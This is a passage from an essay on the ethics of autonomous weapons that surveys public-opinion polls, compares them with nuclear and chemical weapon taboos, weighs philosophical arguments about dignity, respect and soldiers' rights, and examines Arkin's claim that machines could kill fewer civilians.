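Respondents also rated how much they agreed with several statements of principle, again from 1 to 7. The table gives the average ratings for the defence system and for two of these statements.

| Country | The autonomous defence system is appropriate | Using lethal autonomous weapons is morally unacceptable | Machines should never decide about life and death without human control |
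|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 3.89 | 5.52 | 6.13 |
| Germany | 4.15 | 5.65 | 6.17 |
| Finland | 4.22 | 5.43 | 6.12 |
| United States | 4.31 | 5.15 | 6.05 |
| France | 4.42 | 5.39 | 6.12 |
| Italy | 4.65 | 5.73 | 6.14 |
| Spain | 4.87 | 5.71 | 6.09 |
| China | 4.98 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Taiwan | 5.06 | 5.36 | 5.71 |

The autonomous defence system was the least popular of the six uses in every country, but its average rating fell below 4, the midpoint of the 1-to-7 scale, only in the United Kingdom. (The paper mistakenly gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place.) People in all nine countries also agreed, on average, that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control. Respondents in Spain, for example, agreed strongly with this principle but still rated a machine that seems to violate it as fairly appropriate.

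The wording explains some of this. A system that defends against enemy units sounds more like the Phalanx than like a drone hunting for people in a town, and the description doesn't mention civilians. Jungherr and colleagues expect principled opposition would have mattered more if they had described an offensive weapon. Some respondents may also have counted the system as under human control because a person had decided to switch it on, as with the Harpy.

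The averages may also overstate how acceptable the system is, because many people did not rate it. In the United States, 928 people responded to the statement about life and death, but only 779 rated the defence system. Some respondents rated none of the six uses, usually saying they could not assess them. Principled opponents of lethal autonomy were more likely to rate none. In France, 28.5% said they could not assess any of the uses, compared with 6.6% in China. Many people apparently have no settled opinion about military AI.

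Even so, the principle seems to have had limited influence on those who did answer. Jungherr and colleagues estimated how each attitude was related to support while holding the others constant. They measured attitudes in standard deviations, which reflect how much people's answers typically vary. People whose principled opposition was one standard deviation stronger rated the autonomous defence system about 0.17 points lower, while people whose belief that AI benefits society was stronger by the same amount rated it about 0.74 points higher. Across all six uses, principled opposition was almost unrelated to support.

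The authors had not planned the separate analysis of the defence system, and a survey at one moment cannot show what causes what. But if people were treating the principle as a moral line, those who held it firmly should have judged the system much more harshly than those who did not, and the difference was small. It seems more likely that many people sincerely agree with the principle when they read it but judge a particular weapon largely by how they feel about AI and military force.

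Surprisingly, people who saw AI as more dangerous were slightly more supportive of its military uses. They may expect rivals to use a powerful technology and not want their own country to be without it. Jungherr and colleagues connect this with research on perceived threats, including DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel's *AI on the Battlefield?* (2025), which uses a survey of 2,500 Americans. The Gallup respondents who reconsidered when they thought of another country's weapons may have reasoned the same way.

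The survey's nine countries did not include Ukraine, Russia, Israel or India, so it leaves out several publics with recent experience of war or a strong interest in military AI. It would be especially useful to know whether people who live under drone attack favor human control more or less than others do.

### Nuclear and chemical weapons

Public opposition to nuclear weapons also weakens when the weapons look useful, which may make it seem less like a moral line. Scholars of international relations have long argued that governments are restrained from using nuclear weapons by a taboo, a shared inhibition that does not depend on calculating a weapon's usefulness. If Americans had internalised such a taboo, whether a nuclear strike would work better than a conventional one should make little difference to them.

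Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) found in *Atomic Aversion* that the American public had only a weak aversion to using nuclear weapons. Willingness to use them rose dramatically when they were more effective than conventional weapons at destroying an important target. Opponents seemed to worry mainly about setting a precedent, after which other states might use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. That concern is about effects, though not about the people the strike itself would kill.

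So the flexibility that Horowitz and Rosendorf found is not unique to autonomous weapons, and it does not show that people object to them less than to nuclear weapons. The experiments used different stories and offered different choices. The 7% who chose an autonomous drone in Nigeria cannot be compared with the percentage who would accept a nuclear strike elsewhere, because participants in that experiment could instead choose a piloted drone that would do the same job.

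In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) compared several weapons in one experiment. In January 2023 they showed 1,046 American adults descriptions of military strikes, randomly varying the type of weapon, the expected civilian casualties and the effectiveness of the strike. A nuclear strike could appear with few casualties and a conventional strike with many, so the design separates the effect of the weapon from the effect of the stated harm.

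Casualties had the strongest influence on support, and effectiveness mattered too. But people also had clear preferences among the weapons that these factors did not explain. They liked cyber attacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a more acceptable weapon even if it was less effective or would kill more people. This is better evidence for something like a taboo than Press, Sagan and Valentino found.

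However, people were more averse to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones in a 2023 experiment by Michal Smetana and others, which Allison and colleagues discuss. Smetana's group thought this might be because people associate poison gas with "rogue" states.

The two studies may disagree because they led people to think about different things. Comparing nuclear and chemical weapons directly prompts people to consider how they differ, including who tends to use them. When nuclear and chemical strikes appear among many others, with varying casualties and chances of success, people may rely on a quick impression of each weapon, which for a nuclear weapon is a destroyed city. Telling them that a particular strike would kill few people may not remove that image or the fear of what would follow.

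Timing may also have mattered. In December 2022, a month before Allison and colleagues ran their survey, 69% of Americans said Russian threats made them anxious about nuclear war. Law is a less likely reason that nuclear weapons came last. Nearly every country has joined the treaty banning chemical weapons, while the United States belongs to no treaty that explicitly bans nuclear weapons, so respondents who went by the law should have ranked chemical weapons lower than nuclear ones. These explanations are guesses, since neither experiment was designed to account for the other.

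How researchers frame the question can change how people rank two notorious weapons. Allison and colleagues did not ask about autonomous weapons, so their results do not show whether Americans would rank an autonomous strike above or below a nuclear one. They mention autonomous systems only in passing, as an example of precise weapons that may be easier to use because people can disengage morally from their effects. If they are right, the public could become more comfortable with autonomous weapons for a reason that would alarm critics.

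People can also hold general views about nuclear weapons that do not fit their views on particular uses. Herzog (2026) points out in *Rethinking the Deterrence-Disarmament Dichotomy* that some studies find the publics of Western democracies support the nuclear strikes on which deterrence depends, while others find that the same publics want to abolish nuclear arsenals. This is similar to the inconsistency among the Spanish respondents who wanted machines never to decide about life and death, but then accepted a machine that destroys enemy units by itself.

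### What opinion can prove

Public opinion may matter legally because of the Martens Clause, a provision of the laws of war that appears in the 1977 additions to the Geneva Conventions. Where no treaty applies, the clause appeals to the principles of humanity and the "dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that using autonomous weapons would violate the clause because no treaty specifically deals with them and the public rejects them in polls. Concern for public conscience has also helped drive past negotiations on other weapons.

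The United States, Russia and Israel cannot avoid this argument just by saying that existing law is sufficient, because the Martens Clause is part of existing law. But they can dispute what the clause requires, since lawyers interpret it differently and it includes no method for determining what the public conscience dictates.

*How to Engage the Public on the Ethics and Governance* (2015) warns that many polls are open to bias. Some, for instance, ask only about a specific application of a technology and not about its general features. Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka raise nearly the opposite concern, that when pollsters ask about autonomous weapons without any context, the answers may reflect a general dislike of war. Both complaints are fair, but it is difficult to satisfy both at once, because the detail that stops people from imagining whatever weapon they like also limits their answers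 to the case described.

The word "dictates" also suggests that people feel bound by their conscience, and an objection that most of them set aside when the machine is a little more accurate looks more like a preference. It is unclear, too, whose conscience counts. An average of 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed the weapons, but half of the Indian respondents supported them, and a rule of international law is supposed to bind India too. If the public conscience includes the considered judgements of churches, governments and humanitarian organisations as well as individuals' answers to pollsters, then the statements by Guterres and the two popes are also evidence. But they show only what some prominent people think, and defenders of the weapons could cite prominent people of their own.

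Even if nearly everyone opposed autonomous weapons, that would not make autonomous killing wrong. A sceptic can say that the polls largely record disgust, which is a poor guide to ethics because people have been disgusted by many harmless things. Weapons have provoked similar reactions before. Allison and colleagues recount that a church council in 1139 forbade the use of the crossbow against Christians, calling it "hateful to God". Hardly anyone today would think it a special wrong to kill a soldier with a crossbow, and a future public might think the same of killing one with an autonomous weapon.

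Unlike the crossbow, some weapons that people once found revolting still seem worth banning. In 1868 governments agreed to ban exploding bullets because of their brutality, and few people now think the ban was superstitious. There was a good reason to object to these bullets, since they caused terrible injuries that did little to win a battle. Disgust may lead people to such a reason, but it cannot substitute for one. Even if many people sense that autonomous killing is wrong in itself, someone still has to explain why.

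A taboo consists partly of what people feel, so surveys can be direct evidence of whether one exists and how strong it is. Public opinion also affects which treaties governments can negotiate and keep. But the fact that public opposition weakens easily is no better a moral argument than the number of people opposed. Many Americans would accept a nuclear strike if it destroyed its target more reliably, but learning this would change the minds of few people who think such a strike would be wrong. Critics of autonomous weapons can likewise accept the results of the drone experiments and still think the weapons are wrong.

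## Does a killing decided by a machine wrong the person killed?

Philosophers who think autonomous killing is wrong in itself usually appeal to the dignity of the person killed, the respect that even enemies owe one another, or the reasons for which people may kill. They argue that even a weapon that performed perfectly would wrong the people it killed.

A single case makes the arguments easier to compare. A corporal is carrying ammunition to a trench near the front. He is armed, unhurt and not trying to surrender, and no civilians are nearby, so the laws of war allow the enemy to kill him. Suppose the enemy could do so in any of these ways:

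- A sniper watches him through a scope, recognises him as an enemy soldier and shoots him.
- A gunner fires a shell at map coordinates because a report says that enemy soldiers use the trench there. The gunner never sees the corporal.
- A commander launches an autonomous drone over the area with a target profile for armed people in enemy uniform. An hour later the drone detects the corporal, finds a match and attacks him.

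The corporal dies instantly each time, and no one else is harmed. If killing him with the drone wrongs him and killing him with the other weapons does not, the reason must be how he became the target.

Comparing the drone with a shell matters more than comparing it with a sniper. Armies have long fired artillery at people they cannot see, and hardly anyone apart from pacifists thinks a gunner wrongs enemy soldiers just by not knowing who they are. If an objection to the drone applies equally to the shell, either ordinary artillery is wrong for the same reason or the objection fails. Either way, autonomous killing would not be different in kind for that reason.

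### Dignity

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, made the dignity argument in a 2013 report and returned to it in a 2016 book chapter. Peter Asaro, one of the founders of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, had argued along similar lines in 2012. They object that an autonomous weapon reduces a person to a data point and denies them a human being's consideration, and with it any chance of mercy. The argument goes roughly like this:

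1. Killing someone is compatible with their dignity only if a human being has considered whether that particular person should die.
2. When an autonomous weapon matches a person to its target profile, no human being has considered this.
3. Therefore, killing a person with an autonomous weapon violates their dignity, however accurate the weapon is.

Asaro's appeal to due process is convincing in a courtroom, but soldiers in battle do not get a hearing. Skerker, Purves and Jenkins, in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, quote his view that due process is essentially a right to question the rules and how they apply, and to appeal to "informed human rationality and understanding". If software sentences a defendant and no judge reads the file, the defendant can reasonably complain that nobody heard him, even if the sentence is correct. In battle, a sniper shoots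 a corporal without asking why he enlisted or letting him argue that the rules should not apply to him.

The sniper can still satisfy the first premise if he thinks about the man in his scope before he fires, but the gunner cannot. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, uses this kind of case against the dignity argument. He imagines an artillery operator who fires a mortar shell towards enemy positions, where it may kill anyone or no one. Perhaps nobody will know why it killed one soldier and spared the next. The only explanation is that the dead man was a combatant in the wrong place at the wrong time. Leveringhaus thinks the same explanation applies when a machine kills one combatant rather than another, so if the shell does not violate the soldier's dignity, neither does the machine. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher and the robotics researcher Amanda Sharkey also doubt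 that dignity distinguishes autonomous weapons from other weapons.

This seems to refute the first premise as it stands. A defender could consistently accept that the shell violates the corporal's dignity too, but the objection would then be to impersonal killing in general, and autonomous weapons would be only a recent example.

The defender could instead require only that whoever kills the corporal understands what death is, or at least has a life of their own to lose, even if nobody considers him individually. Leveringhaus doubts that modern soldiers meet even this condition. During the war in Kosovo, NATO pilots released their bombs over given coordinates from 15,000 feet, and he finds it hard to imagine that the value of human life was at the front of their minds. But a pilot who is thinking about something else can still understand what he is doing, while a drone cannot. A better reply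 to the defender is that the commander who launches the drone understands death as well as the gunner does, even though the drone, like the gunner's shell, does not.

The complaint about data points is also less clear than it sounds. The drone at least registers that the corporal has a gun and a uniform, while the shell registers nothing about him. Being a data point may still be worse than being nothing, because a crude assessment can be more degrading than none. A landlord who chooses his tenants by lottery insults nobody, but one who chooses them by the shape of their noses insults the people he turns away. However, the landlord's test is insulting because noses have nothing to do with being a good tenant. The drone's test is whether the corporal is an armed enemy soldier, which is what makes him a lawful target. If the profile used his ethnicity, the insult would be obvious, but it would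 be just as obvious if a sniper used the same test.

The loss of possible mercy is harder to dismiss. Soldiers have often refused to fire on an enemy, even under orders. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons* points out that people who can feel compassion may choose not to kill even when killing is permissible. Leveringhaus, who rejects the dignity argument, bases his own objection on this capacity to refrain. Once an autonomous weapon has selected someone, it carries out its programming, and no person is there to change the decision.

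The corporal has no right to mercy, but perhaps the enemy still owes him a chance of it. People can have a right to be considered for something without having a right to receive it. A prisoner has no right to a pardon, for example, but he may well have a right to have somebody read his petition.

If the corporal is owed a chance of mercy, the gunner owes it to him too, and does not provide it. The sniper might notice that the corporal is very young, or that he has stopped to help a friend, and lower the rifle. The gunner can refuse to fire at the trench, but he cannot spare the corporal in particular, because he does not know the corporal is there. The commander is in much the same position when she launches the drone. An army therefore removes most of the chance of mercy when it replaces the rifle with artillery, before it adds any autonomy.

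Leveringhaus replies to a similar point that even the crew of a high-flying bomber has to decide whether to push the button, whereas an autonomous weapon removes human agency entirely once someone has deployed it. But a shell does the same once fired. The drone differs in that more time passes before it strikes, and things can change in that time. In the hour after the launch, the corporal's army might begin to collapse, and a commander who saw this might have let him go. Losing that chance matters, but how much is lost depends on how long the weapon flies and how much its user can foresee, so the difference looks like one of degree.

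Leveringhaus thinks this loss requires defenders of autonomous weapons to show large humanitarian gains to justify them. He does not claim that it makes autonomous killing impermissible. A violation of dignity would be a stronger objection, because philosophers who think people have a claim to dignity generally refuse to violate it for better overall results.

### Respect between enemies

Robert Sparrow, another founder of the robot arms control committee, developed a different argument. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and Respect*, starts from "War and Massacre", a 1972 essay in which the philosopher Thomas Nagel tried to explain why some acts are wrong even in war. Nagel held that whatever one person intentionally does to another "must be aimed at him as a subject". This does not rule out killing an enemy soldier. It does rule out killing civilians to break their army's will, because the attacker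 then uses them to get at someone else. Sparrow's argument is:

1. Anyone who intentionally kills an enemy must relate to him as one person to another, and must recognise what makes him a legitimate target.
2. When an autonomous weapon launches an attack, no person decides whether the target should live or die, so nobody relates to him in this way.
3. Therefore, the attack disrespects the target, however reliably the weapon can tell soldiers from civilians.

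Sparrow believes this thought lies behind popular unease about killer robots. But he also gives the main objection, which is that the second premise treats the robot as the killer. It may be more accurate to treat the robot as a tool one person uses to kill another. In that case, the relationship that matters is between the commander and the corporal.

The commander doesn't know who the corporal is, but an officer who fires a cruise missile at distant coordinates doesn't know who is there either. When she launches the drone, it isn't yet settled that the corporal will be the one to die, just as it isn't settled who will die when someone lays a mine. Sparrow concludes that neither feature is an absolute barrier to respect. He adds that the comparison doesn't entirely favour the drone, since many people are uneasy about mines and anonymous long-range killing, and the comparison may make them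 more so.

Nagel's principle seems to allow the killing of the corporal in all three cases. The sniper shoots him because he is an enemy soldier, the gunner shells the trench because enemy soldiers use it, and the commander sends the drone to attack enemy soldiers. Skerker and colleagues suggest that Sparrow may have missed the force of Nagel's argument, which they think is more about the person attacked than the attacker. On their reading, an attack respects someone if it responds to something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, and disrespects him if it responds to his ethnicity or his mere presence in an area. The drone might then be more respectful than the shell, which would also have killed a medic who had stepped into the trench.

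Sparrow has a good objection to how advocates of autonomous weapons describe them. They praise the weapons for making complex decisions without human input, but call them mere tools when someone asks about ethics. The more impressive the decisions are, the harder it is to believe that the weapon only transmits its user's intention. In a later article that Skerker and colleagues quote, he argued that the robot's agency could come between the person who launched it and the person killed, so that it would be implausible to say that whoever launched it had killed anyone.

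This creates a difficulty for Sparrow as well. If the drone is a mere tool, the relationship between commander and corporal is intact, and if it is a full moral agent, it can itself recognise what makes the corporal a legitimate target. So the argument works only if the machine has enough agency to interrupt that relationship but not enough to take part in one. Such machines could exist, but Sparrow concedes that at least some of the weapons in early development seemed likely to have no agency at all, and that people should arguably see these as carrying out their commanders' intentions.

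In The Strategy Bridge's version of this worry, if it is wrong to treat people as mere means, it seems wrong to let a mere means decide how to treat them. This argument depends on what "decide" means. The shell is also a mere means, and where it lands determines who dies. Anyone who claims that the drone is worse would have to show that software which selects a target decides in a sense that a falling shell does not, and that it does so in place of the commander.

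Sparrow's final position avoids this problem. He grants that the commander may be the one who kills the corporal and that the drone may be only her means, but argues that the means is disrespectful. Ethics allows a soldier to kill an enemy in horrible ways but forbids him to mutilate the corpse. Mutilation is wrong, even though the dead man doesn't suffer, because it expresses contempt for his humanity, and what counts as contempt depends partly on shared social understandings. Sparrow says most people already feel that sending a robot to kill someone expresses profound disrespect for the value of a human life. That would make the drone strike wrong, but the same objection wouldn't apply to the shell, since people generally regard artillery as an ordinary way to fight.

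Sparrow admits that this makes the case weaker than critics might like. He cites a public opinion survey for the shared understanding, but later surveys suggest that much of the public's hostility fades when the machine makes fewer mistakes. Conventions also change, so the objection could disappear if people became used to such weapons, even though it is non-contingent in the sense that no improvement in the drone would remove it. Sparrow could reply that this is normal for insults. A gesture that means nothing today may have been a serious insult a century ago, and it was wrong to make it then. Still, people who say that machines must never decide to kill usually have a more permanent wrong in mind.

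Jenkins and Purves (2016), replying to Sparrow in an article also titled *Robots and Respect*, argue that his distinction between autonomous and accepted weapons is illusory. They add that if an army could permissibly send soldiers, and could expect to kill fewer civilians by sending autonomous weapons instead, then sending the weapons would be consistent with respect. According to Skerker and colleagues, Sparrow answered that it is a mistake to look only at the civilians whom the weapons spare. He seems right. Saving civilians may make using a weapon right overall, but the soldiers it kills may still have a complaint. In the corporal's case, no civilians are nearby, so sparing them cannot be what makes the attack respectful to him.

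Skerker and colleagues also object that weapons people consider evil in themselves, such as poison gas and napalm, are cruel to their victims, while autonomous weapons need not be. Sparrow's example of the corpse shows that conduct in war can be disrespectful without being cruel, but not whether killing someone with a drone is disrespectful in the same way. To settle that, one would need to say what killing with a drone expresses that killing with a shell does not. Sparrow's answer is that people see killing with a drone as disrespectful.

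### Acting for the right reasons

Jenkins and Purves also argued against autonomous weapons in an earlier paper. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015), Purves, Jenkins and Strawser noted that philosophical arguments against the weapons often lacked substance, and offered two that they thought were better.

One argument is that nobody can reduce moral judgement to a list of rules, so nobody can program it into a machine. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should We Stop Killer Robots?* (2015) objects that programmers may not need such a list, because a machine could infer principles statistically from many examples. This reply is stronger now than it was in 2015, because developers build most AI systems by training them on examples rather than writing out rules. Whether such a system exercises moral judgement is still disputed.

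The other argument is more ambitious, because it grants that a machine might make decisions as good as a person's:

1. Whoever decides to kill someone in war should do so for the reasons that justify the killing.
2. Acting for a reason requires mental states such as beliefs and desires, and probably consciousness.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such states.
4. Therefore, an autonomous weapon that decides to kill someone cannot do so for the right reasons, and there is a serious moral objection to letting it decide.

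To support the first premise, Purves and colleagues imagine a soldier who hates an ethnic group and wants to murder its members. His country fights a just war against an enemy of that ethnicity, and he breaks no rules and kills only lawful targets. It still seems wrong to send him. They also imagine a sociopathic soldier who follows the rules but doesn't feel that a death matters. The drone is more like the sociopath than the racist, because it has no hatred but also no feeling that a death matters.

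The obvious objection is that a machine cannot act for the wrong reasons either. If the sniper shoots the corporal out of hatred, he violates the first premise at least as badly as the drone does, and most people would find his motive worse than no motive. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* (2022) argues that real soldiers are likely but not certain to act for the right reasons. As far as reasons go, it concludes, an army should prefer weapons that cannot act for the wrong ones, unless its soldiers are ideal.

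Skerker and colleagues, two of whom helped to write the original argument, accept that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about wrong reasons would favour replacing them with machines. If the argument is correct, machines lack reasons whatever the state of technology. But whether that lack counts against using them depends partly on the contingent fact of how soldiers actually behave.

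The objection that the drone is only an instrument applies here too. Nobody objects that the shell has no reasons for killing the corporal, because the gunner has them. On this view, the commander's reasons should also be enough when she uses a drone. She launched it to stop enemy soldiers from supplying the trench, and the corporal was one of them. Like the gunner, she had no reason to prefer his death to that of the man behind him.

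Burri, quoted in *A case for “killer robots”*, thinks an autonomous weapon does not need sophisticated moral reasoning, as long as a conscientious commander uses it only where it can identify conditions that make killing permissible. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, reaches a similar conclusion about autonomous munitions. He sees no significant ethical difference between firing one and firing a bullet, since in both cases a person chooses to fire based on presumably sufficient information. He worries more about an autonomous aircraft or ship that patrols in search of insurgents, mainly because its user would find it harder to predict and control.

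Purves and colleagues could say that the commander had reasons for deciding that enemy soldiers should die, but that the drone, which has no reasons, decided that the corporal should. They accept an odd consequence of this view for mines. An improved mine that could recognise soldiers and spare everyone else would choose whom to kill without the right reasons, so it would face a serious objection that does not apply to an ordinary mine. They add that the objection can be outweighed, and that the improved mine would be better in one respect because it would spare civilians. Similarly, using the drone would involve a wrong that using the shell would not, because the drone checks whom it is about to kill.

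Even if the argument succeeds, it may not show that anyone wrongs the corporal. Leveringhaus distinguishes two traditions in the ethics of killing. One, which goes back to Thomas Aquinas, focuses on the killer's intentions, and the other on whether the target has made himself liable to attack. The hateful sniper does something ugly on the first view, but on the second he may be a bad man who has killed someone he was allowed to kill. The corporal could not easily claim to be wronged by a shot that would have been acceptable if the sniper had fired it without hatred. If autonomous killing is wrong only because of what is missing in the killer, it may be wrong without wronging the victim.

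### What soldiers permit each other to do

Skerker and colleagues try to repair all of these arguments by starting from the victim's rights. In ordinary life, killing the corporal would violate his right to life. They need to explain why the sniper may kill him anyway, and they do it with the traditional view that soldiers on both sides of a war have equal permission to attack each other. Roughly, they argue:

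1. A soldier does not wrong an enemy soldier by lawfully killing him, because each side has given up the right not to be attacked by the other.
2. A person can give up such a right only to someone who can bear duties, and this requires an understanding of the value of human life.
3. An autonomous weapon has no such understanding, and a commander cannot transfer her permission to it.
4. Therefore, a commander who sends an autonomous weapon to target an enemy soldier violates his rights.

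This agreement is implicit. On this view, soldiers who enlist accept a role whose rules allow each side to attack the other and give both some protection from needless suffering. The authors compare the commander to an accountant. A client who lets her accountant look at her private papers does not thereby allow the accountant to send them to another firm.

Skerker and colleagues distinguish the drone's killing of the corporal from the other two. The sniper and the gunner are people to whom the corporal has given up his right, and they do the targeting themselves. Distance does not matter, they think, because a missile officer on a submarine can still grapple with the weight of what he is doing, even if he never sees the result. But they claim that the drone targets the corporal on its own, and that he never gave up his right to a machine. On their view, he would have grounds to resent the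 commander who sent the drone, but not the sniper.

This argument answers several of the earlier objections. The wrong is clearly done to the corporal, and it does not depend on his receiving individual attention. It also does not matter that soldiers sometimes kill from hatred, because they need only the capacity to act for moral reasons, whether or not they use it. Its proponents accept that an army would also wrong its enemies by sending trained dogs, children or sadistic sociopaths to kill them. Whether the sniper wrongs the corporal would then depend on the sniper's psychology, even if nobody could ever tell.

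One could object that the drone is only the means by which the commander kills. Skerker and colleagues accept this for simple weapons. If a weapon is not sophisticated enough to follow the moral rules of war, a person kills with it and delegates nothing to it. A drone that matches people to a profile of guns and uniforms could easily be such a weapon. Their argument may then apply only to advanced autonomous weapons, not crude ones, which is nearly the reverse of what many campaigners fear.

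They reply that they are concerned with advanced weapons, which could follow the rules as well as a soldier without being moral agents. Such a weapon might see more and react faster, and so make fewer mistakes about the facts and in carrying out an attack, while still being unable to judge what matters morally. That is plausible, but it makes the distinction between crude and advanced weapons puzzling. Seeing better and reacting faster do not normally turn a tool into something else. If the advanced drone differs from the crude one only in these ways, it is not clear why the commander kills with the crude drone but hands the killing over to the advanced one.

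The comparison with the accountant is also less helpful than it seems. Passing the papers to another firm would show them to people the client never agreed to trust. But most clients would not object if the accountant ran their papers through software, because they would still regard the accountant as the one who had read them. Likewise, the corporal could give up his right to the commander rather than to the drone, and let her choose among lawful weapons.

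Skerker and colleagues try to explain why many people recoil from the idea of a robot that kills. They do not claim to have settled the question, and they expect their view of soldiers' rights to be controversial. One of the three finds death by robot no more horrifying than death by terrorist. On their account, soldiers accept the rules of war partly because both sides benefit from them. If a drone could recognise surrender more reliably than a frightened teenage soldier, both sides' soldiers might have good reason to accept its use too.

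## Would a more accurate and accountable machine remove the objection?

The corporal's death was lawful however it came about. Many people who worry about autonomous weapons are thinking of mistaken killings, such as that of a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle or a soldier who has already raised his hands. If machines made fewer of these mistakes than soldiers do, and someone was always held accountable for the rest, there might be little left to object to. Some engineers and strategists go further and argue that armies ought to use such machines.

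### Arkin's case

The roboticist Ronald Arkin gave the best-known version of this argument in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). He claims that a machine could obey the laws of war better than soldiers, who in his view obey them rather poorly, but he doubts that a machine will ever behave perfectly in battle.

A soldier who can't tell whether the figure in a doorway is armed may shoot first, because waiting could get him killed. A robot can wait, since its army would lose only a machine. It could also have better sensors, combine reports from many sources more quickly, and operate without fear or anger. People under stress tend to fit new information to what they already expect, and Arkin thinks this is partly why the crew of an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He also hopes that robots serving alongside soldiers would record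 any crimes they observed, and that soldiers who knew this would commit fewer.

His evidence about soldiers comes largely from a survey of American troops in Iraq, which the US Army's Surgeon General published in 2006. About 10% of soldiers and marines said they had mistreated civilians, for example by hitting them or needlessly smashing their property. Seventeen per cent agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents, and fewer than half would have reported a comrade for unethical behaviour. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

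These figures support Arkin's claim that soldiers break the rules and that anger is part of the reason. But they don't measure how often troops shoot the wrong person, and Arkin had no similar figures for machines. He listed "daunting problems" that engineers had yet to solve, including how a robot would tell combatants from civilians and how to make clear who is responsible for what it does.

Many atrocities are also deliberate, not the result of soldiers losing control. Armies have killed civilians to punish them, to drive them out, or because it helped to win the war, as Arkin himself notes. A robot's calm does not protect civilians from a commander who wants them dead, whereas a soldier might refuse the order. Arkin also cites a Second World War finding, which historians have since disputed, that only 15% of the American soldiers interviewed had fired at the enemy during an engagement.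 He presents this as evidence that it is hard to turn people into effective soldiers, but it could equally be evidence of a restraint that armies would lose by replacing soldiers with machines.

Arkin later suggested that there could be a "moral imperative" to use autonomous weapons. In *Lethal Autonomous Robots and the Plight of the Noncombatant* (2016), he compared this idea with Human Rights Watch's view that armies fighting in towns should use precision-guided munitions because such munitions are likely to kill fewer civilians. He also warned against deploying autonomous weapons hastily.

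The defence analyst T. X. Hammes made a more political version of the case in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* (2023). He borrows some of Arkin's reasoning, for example when he says that a mine designed to tell combatants from civilians is probably less dangerous to civilians than one that isn't. But his main argument is that a democracy must not send its citizens to war without the weapons they need to win. Autonomous drones can keep fighting when the enemy jams the radio links to their pilots, as both armies do in Ukraine, and they can fight in the battles Hammes expects, with more drones than people could ever fly.

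If autonomous weapons turned out to kill more civilians than human soldiers do, Arkin's argument would fail. Hammes's argument might still hold, because being conquered by a brutal invader could be worse. Hammes accepts that it was right to refuse autonomous weapons when the United States used drones to hunt individuals, since analysts then had days or weeks to assess each strike.

### How accurate are the machines?

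There seems to be no public, independent measurement of how often autonomous weapons attack the wrong target in combat. Developers in Ukraine have claimed that drones are much more likely to hit when software steers them over the last stretch of flight. But a higher hit rate doesn't show that the software identifies targets correctly, because a drone that hits an ambulance has still hit its target if the software selected that ambulance.

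Outsiders would find it hard to measure misidentification, because armies keep their data secret and manufacturers have a financial interest in the results. Even an honest army would have to find out who the dead were after each strike, often in places its investigators can't reach. Arkin and Noel Sharkey are therefore mostly making expert guesses when they disagree about whether machines will put civilians at less risk.

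*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) gives a reason to be careful with any accuracy figure a manufacturer might publish. Wood and Rebera point out that nobody, including the developers, can see how a large machine-learning system gets from its data to its answer. They imagine one that flags an unarmed man as a threat, a mistake that could kill him if the software controls an autonomous weapon. The users can't guard against this by restricting where they send the weapon, because they may not know what kinds of mistake it could make. The example is hypothetical and they report no error rates, but it suggests that a rate measured on a test range may not hold in an unfamiliar city.

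Accuracy presumably also depends heavily on the target. Even Sparrow accepts in *Robots and Respect* that existing systems can reliably tell military equipment from civilian equipment in some settings, such as air combat and submarine warfare. Tanks and warships mostly look different from cars and merchant ships on radar or infrared. People are much harder to classify. A machine would have to distinguish a rifle from a metal tube or a folded umbrella, and allow for places where civilians routinely carry rifles. It would also have to distinguish a soldier lying unconscious from one lying in ambush. Sparrow doubts that a computer could do this without something close to human intelligence.

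Arkin's evidence that soldiers behave badly comes from Iraq, where they were fighting insurgents who lived among civilians. This is awkward for his argument, because Sparrow expects machines to do worst in that kind of war.

Machines have also failed in settings that ought to be easy. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both men on board. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

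People were supervising the Patriots, so the machines did not act alone, and hurried human approval is a problem in itself. But the cases show that targeting software can mistake a friendly jet for an enemy missile, even in a sky with hardly any civilians. They don't provide an error rate. Coalition aircraft flew tens of thousands of missions in that war, and nobody knows how many friendly aircraft soldiers would have shot down without the software.

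### Fewer mistakes per attack, but more attacks

Real figures are lacking, but suppose an army's crews misidentify 5 of every 100 targets they attack, and its autonomous weapons misidentify 3. In 1,000 attacks, the crews would carry out 50 wrongful strikes and the machines 30, so the army could prevent 20 by switching to machines.

But the number of attacks may not stay at 1,000. If the new weapons are cheap and need no pilots, commanders can attack targets they would once have left alone. At about 1,667 attacks, the machines would carry out 50 wrongful strikes, and beyond that point they would do more harm in total, even though each attack is less likely to be a mistake. At 2,000 attacks, they would carry out 60.

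An increase of that size is plausible. Hammes expects armies to have thousands of drones in the air at once, and says they will no longer have the "luxury" of debating the impact on a single target. The features that he thinks make autonomous weapons necessary could also cancel out the benefit Arkin hopes for.

These sums treat every wrongful strike as equally harmful. If a drone's small warhead killed one person where a crew's bomb would have killed ten, the machines could make many more mistakes and still kill fewer people. The mistakes could also come all at once, because a software fault affects every drone that runs the software, while a tired crew affects only its own strikes. An average of 3 in 100 might mean months without an error and then a day on which the drones attack every bus of a certain shape.

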